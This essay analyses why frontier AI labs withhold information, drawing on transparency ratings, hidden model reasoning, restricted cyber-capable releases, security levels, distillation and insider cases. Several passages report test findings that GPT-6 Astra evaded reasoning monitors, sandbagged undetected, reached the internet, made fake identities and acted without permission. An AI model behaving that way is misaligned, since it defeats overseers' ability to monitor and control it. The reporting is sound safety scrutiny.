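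The most open companies may have less to lose by disclosing information. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data, but the model is small and a frontier lab would learn little from its budget. Companies disclosed least about the models that outsiders believe took the most computing power. IBM's answers show that no law or technical obstacle prevents a company from answering nearly every question, but they don't show that OpenAI could do so with as little harm to its competitive position.

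AI21 Labs is a better comparison because it faced much the same questions twice. In 2024 it published the computing power used for training (6 × 10²³ operations), the energy consumed and the estimated carbon emissions. In 2025 it published none of these for its newer model and pointed to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Fear of competitors could explain the change, but AI21 did not give that reason for withholding its energy or carbon figures.

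OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. Rivals already knew about Azure, so commercial secrecy could only have protected news of a change. This is a small case, but it comes close to failing the prior-knowledge test.

A newer rating gives the frontier labs more credit because it covers different things. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, graded nine companies on information sharing in July 2026. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six a D+ or worse. The grades cover matters such as instructions to the model, incident reports and public positions on regulation, and a lab can do well on all of them without revealing how it trained its models.

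The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both promised more openness in September 2026. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposed that the companies start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, a number they already have.

### The reasons companies gave the index

Companies used to leave many of the index's questions blank. By 2025 some had begun to say when they were withholding an answer, and sometimes why. Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 of the 100 questions, saying it withheld the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged withholding 33 answers but gave no reason. Google acknowledged withholding 30 and gave more specific reasons for some of them.

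| Company | What it withheld | Stated reason | Purpose that the reason fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answers to 27 questions | Competitive advantage and intellectual property | Commercial secrecy |
| Google | Training data and its sources | Attackers could poison the data | Hazard control |
| Google | Computing power and model design | Disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help reverse engineering | Commercial secrecy and hazard control |
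| Google | Total cost of building a model | Confidential business information | Commercial secrecy |
| Google | Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to report it | None |
| Google | Some details of distribution and effects on society | Difficulty of measurement | None |
| Amazon | Answers to 33 questions | None | Unknown |

Data poisoning means planting text where a company will collect it, so that a model trained on it misbehaves. An attacker would want to know which websites Google copies. But Google also withheld the size of its training data and the share in each language, which would not help an attacker much. Google's stated purpose could therefore explain only some of what it withheld about its data.

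The lack of a standard method is an odd reason to withhold environmental figures. It makes different companies' figures hard to compare, but a company can still publish its own and explain how it calculated them. IBM and Writer both disclosed the energy and water they used in training.

Google gave a commercial reason and a security reason for withholding its exact computing power figure. It argued that competitors could infer its approach from the number, and that the number, together with other facts, "could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach". The commercial reason is persuasive, because a rival could use the number to estimate how much Google invested. The security reason would justify withholding almost anything, since nearly any fact is more useful to an attacker in combination with others. I would put little weight on it unless Google could name an attack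 that the number makes easier.

No company told the researchers that it feared being sued. Yet Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Wan and colleagues think such cases discourage openness about training data. Companies are unlikely to volunteer that reason, so its absence from the list is no evidence either way. No company mentioned foreign states either, and that omission is more informative. Any company would be happy to cite counterintelligence, so it probably wasn't the main reason in 2025, although Google's "bad actors" might include spies.

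A company can easily give a reason that isn't its real one, so a stated reason cannot establish a motive. Outsiders can still learn from it by checking whether it also explains everything else the company withholds. A specific reason, such as data poisoning, may turn out not to explain the rest. Anthropic's reason is so general that it fits nearly any company document, so outsiders learn little from it.

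### Why the labs hide their models' reasoning

The reasons a company gives for continued secrecy can also change. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety without saying which reason applied to which withheld facts. It was more explicit in September 2024, when it released o1, its first model to write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning and said it had weighed user experience, its competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

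Wanting to monitor a model's reasoning is a good but awkward reason to hide it. If OpenAI trained a model to keep its reasoning presentable, the model might learn to leave out what a monitor should catch. OpenAI therefore preferred to leave the reasoning unpolished, and did not want customers to read reasoning that might break its rules. This comes close to openly admitting that the company wanted to avoid scrutiny, though the policy serves a safety purpose. By November 2026 OpenAI was emphasising cyber safety and national security.

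Anthropic showed users the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models a few months later. In 2025 its developer documentation, *Extended thinking*, stated that summaries kept the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", without specifying whose misuse. Anthropic now tells developers that they see only a summary of the reasoning or nothing, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that their software must send back in longer conversations. It now says more specifically that it encrypts the reasoning to prevent illicit distillation, which often involves thousands of fake accounts.

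Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation can serve both commercial and national security purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes distillation as a way for competitors to acquire abilities quickly and cheaply, and as a national security risk because the copies lack safeguards against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Both descriptions may be accurate. But a company that would lose customers to a copy has a sufficient commercial reason to hide the reasoning, and would probably do so even if every copier were a harmless firm in a friendly country.

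The terms of access also suggest secrecy aimed at competitors and foreign states. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna found encrypted text where he expected the model's reasoning. He then read Anthropic's documentation and noted that customers can get the full output under an enterprise agreement. A company hiding embarrassing reasoning from everyone would not sell access to it. A contract lets Anthropic identify the reader and forbid copying, which suits commercial and counterintelligence secrecy. Ordinary users still have a legitimate complaint, because Anthropic charges them for the full reasoning and they cannot check what they paid for.

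### Restricted releases in 2026

Hazard control explains the restricted releases of 2026 better than it explains hidden reasoning. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but declined to make it generally available. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access to a consortium of technology companies through Project Glasswing. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic's reason was to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

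Several features of the restriction fit that reason. Anthropic admitted organisations that could repair software. It also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card without making the model commercially available. It therefore passed the partial-release test, because readers learned about the danger without getting the tool. The consortium included Amazon Web Services, whose parent company trains competing models. This is only weak evidence against commercial secrecy, because Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic.

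Calling a model "too dangerous to release" can also serve as advertising, so independent confirmation of the danger matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview and largely confirmed the danger. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

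AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because its test networks had no active defenders and the tests didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. The findings support Anthropic's caution about a world with many badly defended systems, but they don't independently confirm every claim Anthropic made about the model.

A version of the prior-knowledge test soon applied to the restriction on Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations, and Developments Today's *Benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance* described GPT-5.5 and Mythos as about level. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public. The blogger bayesiansapien (2026) concluded in *UK AISI*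 that the justification for restricting Mythos no longer held.

I think that conclusion went too far. AISI tests what a model can do, but the public gets a model with safeguards, so customers who bought GPT-5.5 did not necessarily get everything the institute measured. The tie was also brief. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. Still, the comparison shows how quickly this kind of secrecy loses its point. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in February that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both models had beaten that estimate.

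Anthropic did widen access, as a company controlling a hazard would be expected to, though not smoothly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, and later set up verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for access. It developed the Fable models for everybody else, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic now withholds certain abilities instead of the whole model.

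When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days under export-control powers, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mythos 5 became unavailable too, and Anthropic then restored it to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic's own expansion of access had included defenders in more than fifteen countries, because a flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who runs it. Officials guarding against foreign states start with nationality, so the government's purpose and Anthropic's led to different groups getting access to closely related models.

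OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level under the company's safety rules. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards, then made it generally available but at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testing firms, supports the claim that hacking ability rose sharply: Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so its evidence is less independent than AISI's.

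OpenAI also released the details that are consistent with hazard control. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, so 8.5% got past the model's own refusals. It described two previously unknown software flaws that the model found during testing, and reported them to the maintainers.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had commercial motives. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* noted that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had just loosened some safeguards after customers complained of too many refusals, cutting interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%. Danger explains why Anthropic restricted these abilities, but customers clearly influenced how tightly it did so. Secrecy aimed at competitors would not explain the arrangement, since any competitor can read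 the test scores and outside organisations can apply to use the model.

### Late reports and unwelcome findings

The mildest way to hide bad news is to delay it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published the model's first safety results about three weeks later, in a report that outside experts considered short on detail. Google said it had waited because the March release was experimental.

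Fear of rivals cannot explain Google's three-week delay in publishing the report, because rivals could read it when it came out. The delay would not make a dangerous detail safe either. Google may have been in a hurry to launch and finished the paperwork afterwards, or it may have preferred that reporters write about the launch without the safety results. An outsider would need to compare many launches to tell which. If reports with good results also came late, haste would be the better explanation.

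Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their models' risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good scores help to sell a model, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because some risk results are more sensitive than a mathematics score. But a company can safely publish a failure rate, as OpenAI later did for Astra.

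Some companies have nevertheless published findings that made them look bad. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Investors may still have read this as good news, since a frightening ability is also impressive.

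OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. It is hard to see what OpenAI gained commercially by reporting this, and the finding invites the criticism that a company avoiding scrutiny would fear. Yet OpenAI did not discuss recurrent depth, the rumoured design that might explain the change. A company keeping secrets from its competitors would be expected to withhold the design but not the test results.

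OpenAI also published incidents in which its models reached the public internet during security tests that AISI and Irregular ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes in Astra's system card, the technical document about the model's safety. Zhu found that most changes to safety frameworks came without that kind of notice.

The company disclosed less in its launch announcement than in its system card. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security firm Socket, compared the two. The system card described outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the volunteers who maintain shared software, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without it. The announcement omitted these findings but reported that Sol, the older model, had gone beyond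 its authorised target 48% of the time, against 0% for Astra. The safety overview did disclose the monitoring problem, but its seven main points also omit the simulated attacks on maintainers.

OpenAI published the bad news but put some of it where fewer people would look. I count this as weak evidence that it was avoiding scrutiny, far weaker than if it had withheld the findings, because Socket and anyone else with patience could find them. OpenAI displayed bad news about the old model more prominently, presumably because it makes the new model look good.

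### Redactions under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has given outsiders a firmer basis for comparing what AI companies disclose since January 2026. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks in each report. A developer that published its safety results three weeks after releasing a model would now risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

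California's law allows a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Protecting trade secrets is commercial secrecy, national security covers counterintelligence, and public safety is hazard control. Cybersecurity can serve any of these purposes, depending on who is trying to break in. The law does not list reputation or legal liability as grounds for redaction, so a company may not remove a finding just because it is embarrassing.

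A developer that redacts information must state in the published version what kind it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the full text for five years. An explanation such as "we removed the steps by which the model produced a toxin, on grounds of public safety" lets readers ask why the developer also removed the success rate, whereas the label "confidential" would give them very little to test.

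The California law does not require developers to publish their training data, their models' design or the computing power they used, so companies need no legal ground for withholding most of what the transparency index covers. When a company redacts a safety report, readers see only a description of the redaction and must trust that it is accurate. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, could compare that description with the stored original.

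## Which adversaries the companies' security measures are built to stop

Companies can give any reason they like for keeping secrets, but security takes staff and slows research, so they tend to protect themselves against the people they most expect to steal from them. Their security measures can therefore be better evidence of whom they fear than their public statements, provided that the measures stop some adversaries and not others. Many measures don't meet this condition. A strong password, for example, works equally well against a competitor and a foreign spy.

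Contracts and lawsuits work mainly against domestic rivals. A non-compete clause stops a departing researcher from joining a competitor for a set time, but a spy would ignore it. The threat of a trade secret suit deters a company whose assets an American court can seize, but has little effect on a foreign government. Clauses that forbid former staff to disparage the company serve only to avoid scrutiny, since they protect no training methods. Stopping a foreign intelligence service requires other measures, such as vetting staff, guarding hardware and checking suppliers.

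Limits on how much data can leave a network protect model weights much better than training methods. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. If a lab lets only one megabyte a second leave the computers that hold them, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy a single terabyte, which gives the lab time to notice. The same limit does not protect a training method, because a researcher can memorize it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. They recommend compartmentalizing information so that each employee learns only what the job requires.

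A terrorist could use finished weights but could not do much with a training method, because training a frontier model takes a fortune in chips. An American rival has the chips to use the method, but it could hardly sell a stolen model without someone finding out. So a lab that mainly protects its weights is probably worried about criminals, terrorists or states, while a lab that mainly divides its research into compartments is probably worried about rivals or states.

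### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND gave the industry a common security scale in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that a system at each level should usually withstand. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

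| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Tighter access to the weights; a programme to detect insiders; two independent layers of defence |
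| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; integrity tests of staff; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on an isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

RAND grouped industrial spies with terrorists and disgruntled employees at SL3 because it judged that stopping any of them takes about the same investment. The level alone therefore can't show whether a lab at SL3 is practising commercial secrecy or hazard control. SL4 is more revealing because RAND found eight methods of attack that were probably beyond every attacker up to the SL3 group but within reach of states. A lab that spends heavily on defences against those eight is almost certainly worried about states.

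Outsiders know little about which security level each company has reached. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met SL3. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, thought it impossible to determine each company's exact level, but noted that Google had described its security for Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2". SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google may do more about insiders than the label implies, but with that description it was not claiming to be secure against industrial spies, let alone foreign intelligence services.

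### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic has its own scale, called AI Safety Levels (ASL), and moved to the third level in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. To get temporary access to model weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also began limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, which it called its most unusual control. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, near the bottom of the 5–10% range anticipated in its policy.

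Anthropic's list of the adversaries these measures were supposed to stop includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that attack widely without a particular target. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights. In its announcement, Anthropic described the controls as "primarily targeting threats from sophisticated non-state actors". This protection is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, though weaker against insiders.

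Anthropic said it left out targeted state attacks because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. Anthropic had upgraded its security because a model might help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a state with its own weapons laboratories does not need that kind of help. This reasoning is about controlling a hazard, whereas measures built for counterintelligence would have made foreign states the top priority.

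The expiry test leads to the same conclusion. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the new protections, and said it might remove them if it found that the model did not need them. A company worried about competitors would have no reason to remove them, since a harmless model can be just as valuable to copy. Still, Anthropic's wider security programme also protects intellectual property other than weights, probably in large part for commercial reasons.

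It is harder to tell which adversaries OpenAI's changes are meant to stop. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security against foreign spying, and had sped up the work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI moved valuable technology onto offline computers, introduced fingerprint scans in its offices and blocked unapproved internet connections. It also restricted which employees could discuss secret projects. These restrictions protect methods, which both rivals and foreign states want. The timing does not settle the question either, because DeepSeek's release gave OpenAI a stronger competitor and a reason to worry about China.

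In 2026, security planning focused more on state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first draft of requirements for data centres that could withstand the most capable of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's security scale from model weights to research methods. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national effort to reach the top level and warned that AI models would increasingly help weaker attackers too. If a criminal group can rent a model that completes long attacks on company networks, as Claude Mythos Preview did in the British government's tests, RAND's 2024 list of what only states can do may already be out of date. Strong security would then be weaker evidence that a company fears states.

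### Whether the labs guard their secrets too weakly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their most important secrets to China. If he was right, counterintelligence can't have been the main purpose of their secrecy, because they hid their methods from the public but left them exposed to the foreign spies best able to steal them.

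Delaney and Acharya give some evidence that the companies' security is weak. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither incident required the resources of a state. Known incidents probably understate the problem, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

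The usual reply is that stronger security is too burdensome. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Even SL4 would significantly reduce productivity and convenience. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab limited access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Protecting methods from the most capable states may be harder still. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Delaney and Acharya add that researchers used to Silicon Valley's open culture might go elsewhere, and that a less careful company might win the race.

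This reply is convincing about SL4 and SL5, because a lab could sincerely fear Chinese intelligence and still conclude that keeping it out would slow research too much. It is much less convincing about the lower levels, where RAND's experts largely agreed on what to do and many organisations already do it. Adopting those measures would not have slowed a lab's research much.

A better objection to Aschenbrenner's inference is that the same reasoning seems to show that the labs were not hiding their methods mainly from competitors either, which hardly anyone would believe. SL3 is the level meant to stop industrial spies, and Belfield put every company below it. But the labs also have legal protection from American competitors. A rival caught with stolen files can expect a lawsuit and perhaps a criminal prosecution, so it has good reason to hire researchers instead of hacking servers. Courts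 can do little to a foreign intelligence service. Weak technical security is therefore compatible with commercial secrecy but not with serious counterintelligence.

A lab may also worry about foreign spies and still spend too little on stopping them. If theft by a foreign state would cost a lab $2 billion in lost business and cost the United States another $20 billion in lost military and industrial advantage, a lab that answers to its investors will spend as if only $2 billion were at stake. Its security would then be weaker than the country needs, even if its security staff focused entirely on foreign spies. So the labs' weak security does not show that they were indifferent to espionage. It does suggest that counterintelligence alone would not have made them as secretive as they were in 2023 and 2024, while competition might have.

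### Distillation and the Frontier Model Forum

Distillation bypasses most of these defences, because the copier only has to open accounts like any other customer and query the model. RAND included distillation among the 38 attacks it listed in 2024, but the experts agreed they were very unsure how well attacks specific to AI would work.

In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and a company that sells access to a model has an interest in making copying sound large and sinister. Still, the figures help to explain why Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning.

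One cannot tell from the number of exchanges whether the three developers were acting for the Chinese government or just wanted a better product cheaply. Most of the traffic came from MiniMax, a commercial start-up, and the copying would make business sense without government involvement.

The American labs' response is more informative. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect distillation. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. If OpenAI cared only about its American competitors, it would have little reason to help Anthropic and might welcome someone undercutting Claude. Cooperation between such close rivals is good evidence that their motive is not purely domestic competition.

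The companies' sharing of details about suspicious accounts is weaker evidence of counterintelligence, because a cheap Chinese model takes customers from all three. Competitors in many industries cooperate against a foreign producer that threatens them all. The details would also tell a rival almost nothing about how to train a model. The evidence would be stronger if the companies shared something commercially valuable to protect one another from a foreign state, such as a description of a training method they believed spies were after.

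The US government treats distillation as more than a commercial dispute. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the labs stand to gain commercially from this concern. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies.

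The scope of the rules that the labs ask for could help distinguish security motives from commercial ones. Counterintelligence would justify action against developers that copied American models or worked for a foreign state, but not restrictions on an open model that a foreign company had developed independently, even though such a model could take just as many customers from OpenAI. Advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft would lead to such restrictions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was no argument against openness, but the company had not specified what national rules it wanted.

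### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

American prosecutors tried and failed to prove in court that a theft from an AI company had served a foreign state. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's specialised AI chips, the systems built from them, and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During this period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

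Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, for taking the same seven categories of secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding first argued that these counts could not apply because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument because the statute does not require government sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. But according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

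In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The evidence of a link to the Chinese state included his late-2023 application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities, in which he wrote that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure that matched the international level. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

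Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August and let the seven theft convictions stand. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it any trade secrets. He found that Ding had, at most, developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

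Ding's sentence was light. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that he received one day less than a year, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department nevertheless announced sanctions on five Chinese entities that it linked to the theft: Ding's own company, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities (VOA, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the government could act without first winning back the espionage convictions.

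The acquittal concerns Ding's intentions, but the trial also showed why Google valued the documents. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and make it less dependent on Nvidia. Google therefore had enough commercial reason to keep the files secret, whatever use a foreign state might have made of them. The government had a different reason for wanting them protected, so its decision to prosecute Ding for espionage is not evidence of Google's purpose.

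The case also shows that Google's security did little to stop an employee with legitimate access. Ding uploaded files for about eleven months and was still working at Google that December, when he downloaded them to his own computer. Google eventually detected the copying, reported it and testified, but by then an engineer who hoped to get rich had taken the files. A trained spy in the same job could presumably have done the same.

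## What insiders, leaks and lawsuits have revealed

Some employees of AI companies, unlike Linwei Ding, have talked to reporters because they thought the public should know something. xAI has had to defend its secrecy in court. In cases like these, outsiders learn what a company withheld and can check whether the company's reason explains the secrecy.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google researchers invented the Transformer and published it, and competitors built their products on it. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder by requiring researchers to get several approvals first. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite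 AI talent*, describes a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

The embargo looks like ordinary commercial secrecy. It gives Google six months to use an idea before its competitors read about it, but it would do little to stop a terrorist, who could wait until it ended.

But the same review also stopped papers that would have taught competitors very little. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind did not let researchers publish comparisons that put its Gemini models in a bad light. Anyone can buy access to Gemini, so a rival could run the comparison itself, and Google's customers would have learned more from such a paper than its rivals would. The paper would have harmed Google by telling people something true about its product, so this part of the policy was scrutiny avoidance.

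DeepMind also held back research on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation, since publishing a competitor's flaws would normally help Google. Hazard control would explain a delay while OpenAI repaired the flaws. But according to ITdaily, DeepMind did not want to appear "hostile". If that is right, managers may have feared that OpenAI's researchers would publish flaws in DeepMind's models in return, since companies that avoid criticising each other all face less criticism.

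Once managers have to approve every paper to protect Google's methods, they also see the embarrassing ones and can stop those with no extra effort, so one set of rules can serve both purposes without anyone planning it. An outsider could tell the purposes apart with a list of the delayed papers and their publication dates. If papers on useful methods came out after six months and unflattering comparisons never did, the embargo would explain only the delay to the first group.

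DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. It probably still publishes a great deal, but that does not rebut the complaint, because reviewers can favour flattering papers however many they approve.

The rules may have driven staff away. Nolan reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The figures come from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. Its founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. It also coincided with huge salary offers from competitors and a shift towards commercial products, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed. If they did drive people away, they partly defeated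 their own purpose, because 60% of those who left in the past year took their knowledge to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper explained why former OpenAI employees said so little about the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her main findings. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that bound them to confidentiality and forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging the agreement would have broken it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and said it could prevent the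 sale of the equity.

Protecting secrets from competitors can explain the confidentiality clause but not the ban on criticism, which covers statements that reveal no secret. The ban's lifetime term does not fit this purpose either, because few training methods will still be worth protecting in ten years.

A more innocent explanation is that a lawyer copied the clause from a template. Plenty of companies ask departing staff not to disparage them, usually in return for severance pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the equity provision, that it should never have been in any document and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported days later that leaked documents signed by Altman and other senior executives suggested otherwise. Executives can sign documents without reading them closely,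 so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew about the provision, but they make it harder to blame it on a junior lawyer.

OpenAI's decision to drop its clause against criticism is better evidence of the clause's purpose than the wording is. Soon after the reports, the company said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it. It also wrote to them that it would not cancel their equity. Only the press coverage had changed in the meantime, not the risk from competitors, spies or criminals. A company would be unlikely to give up protection for a training method because of bad press.

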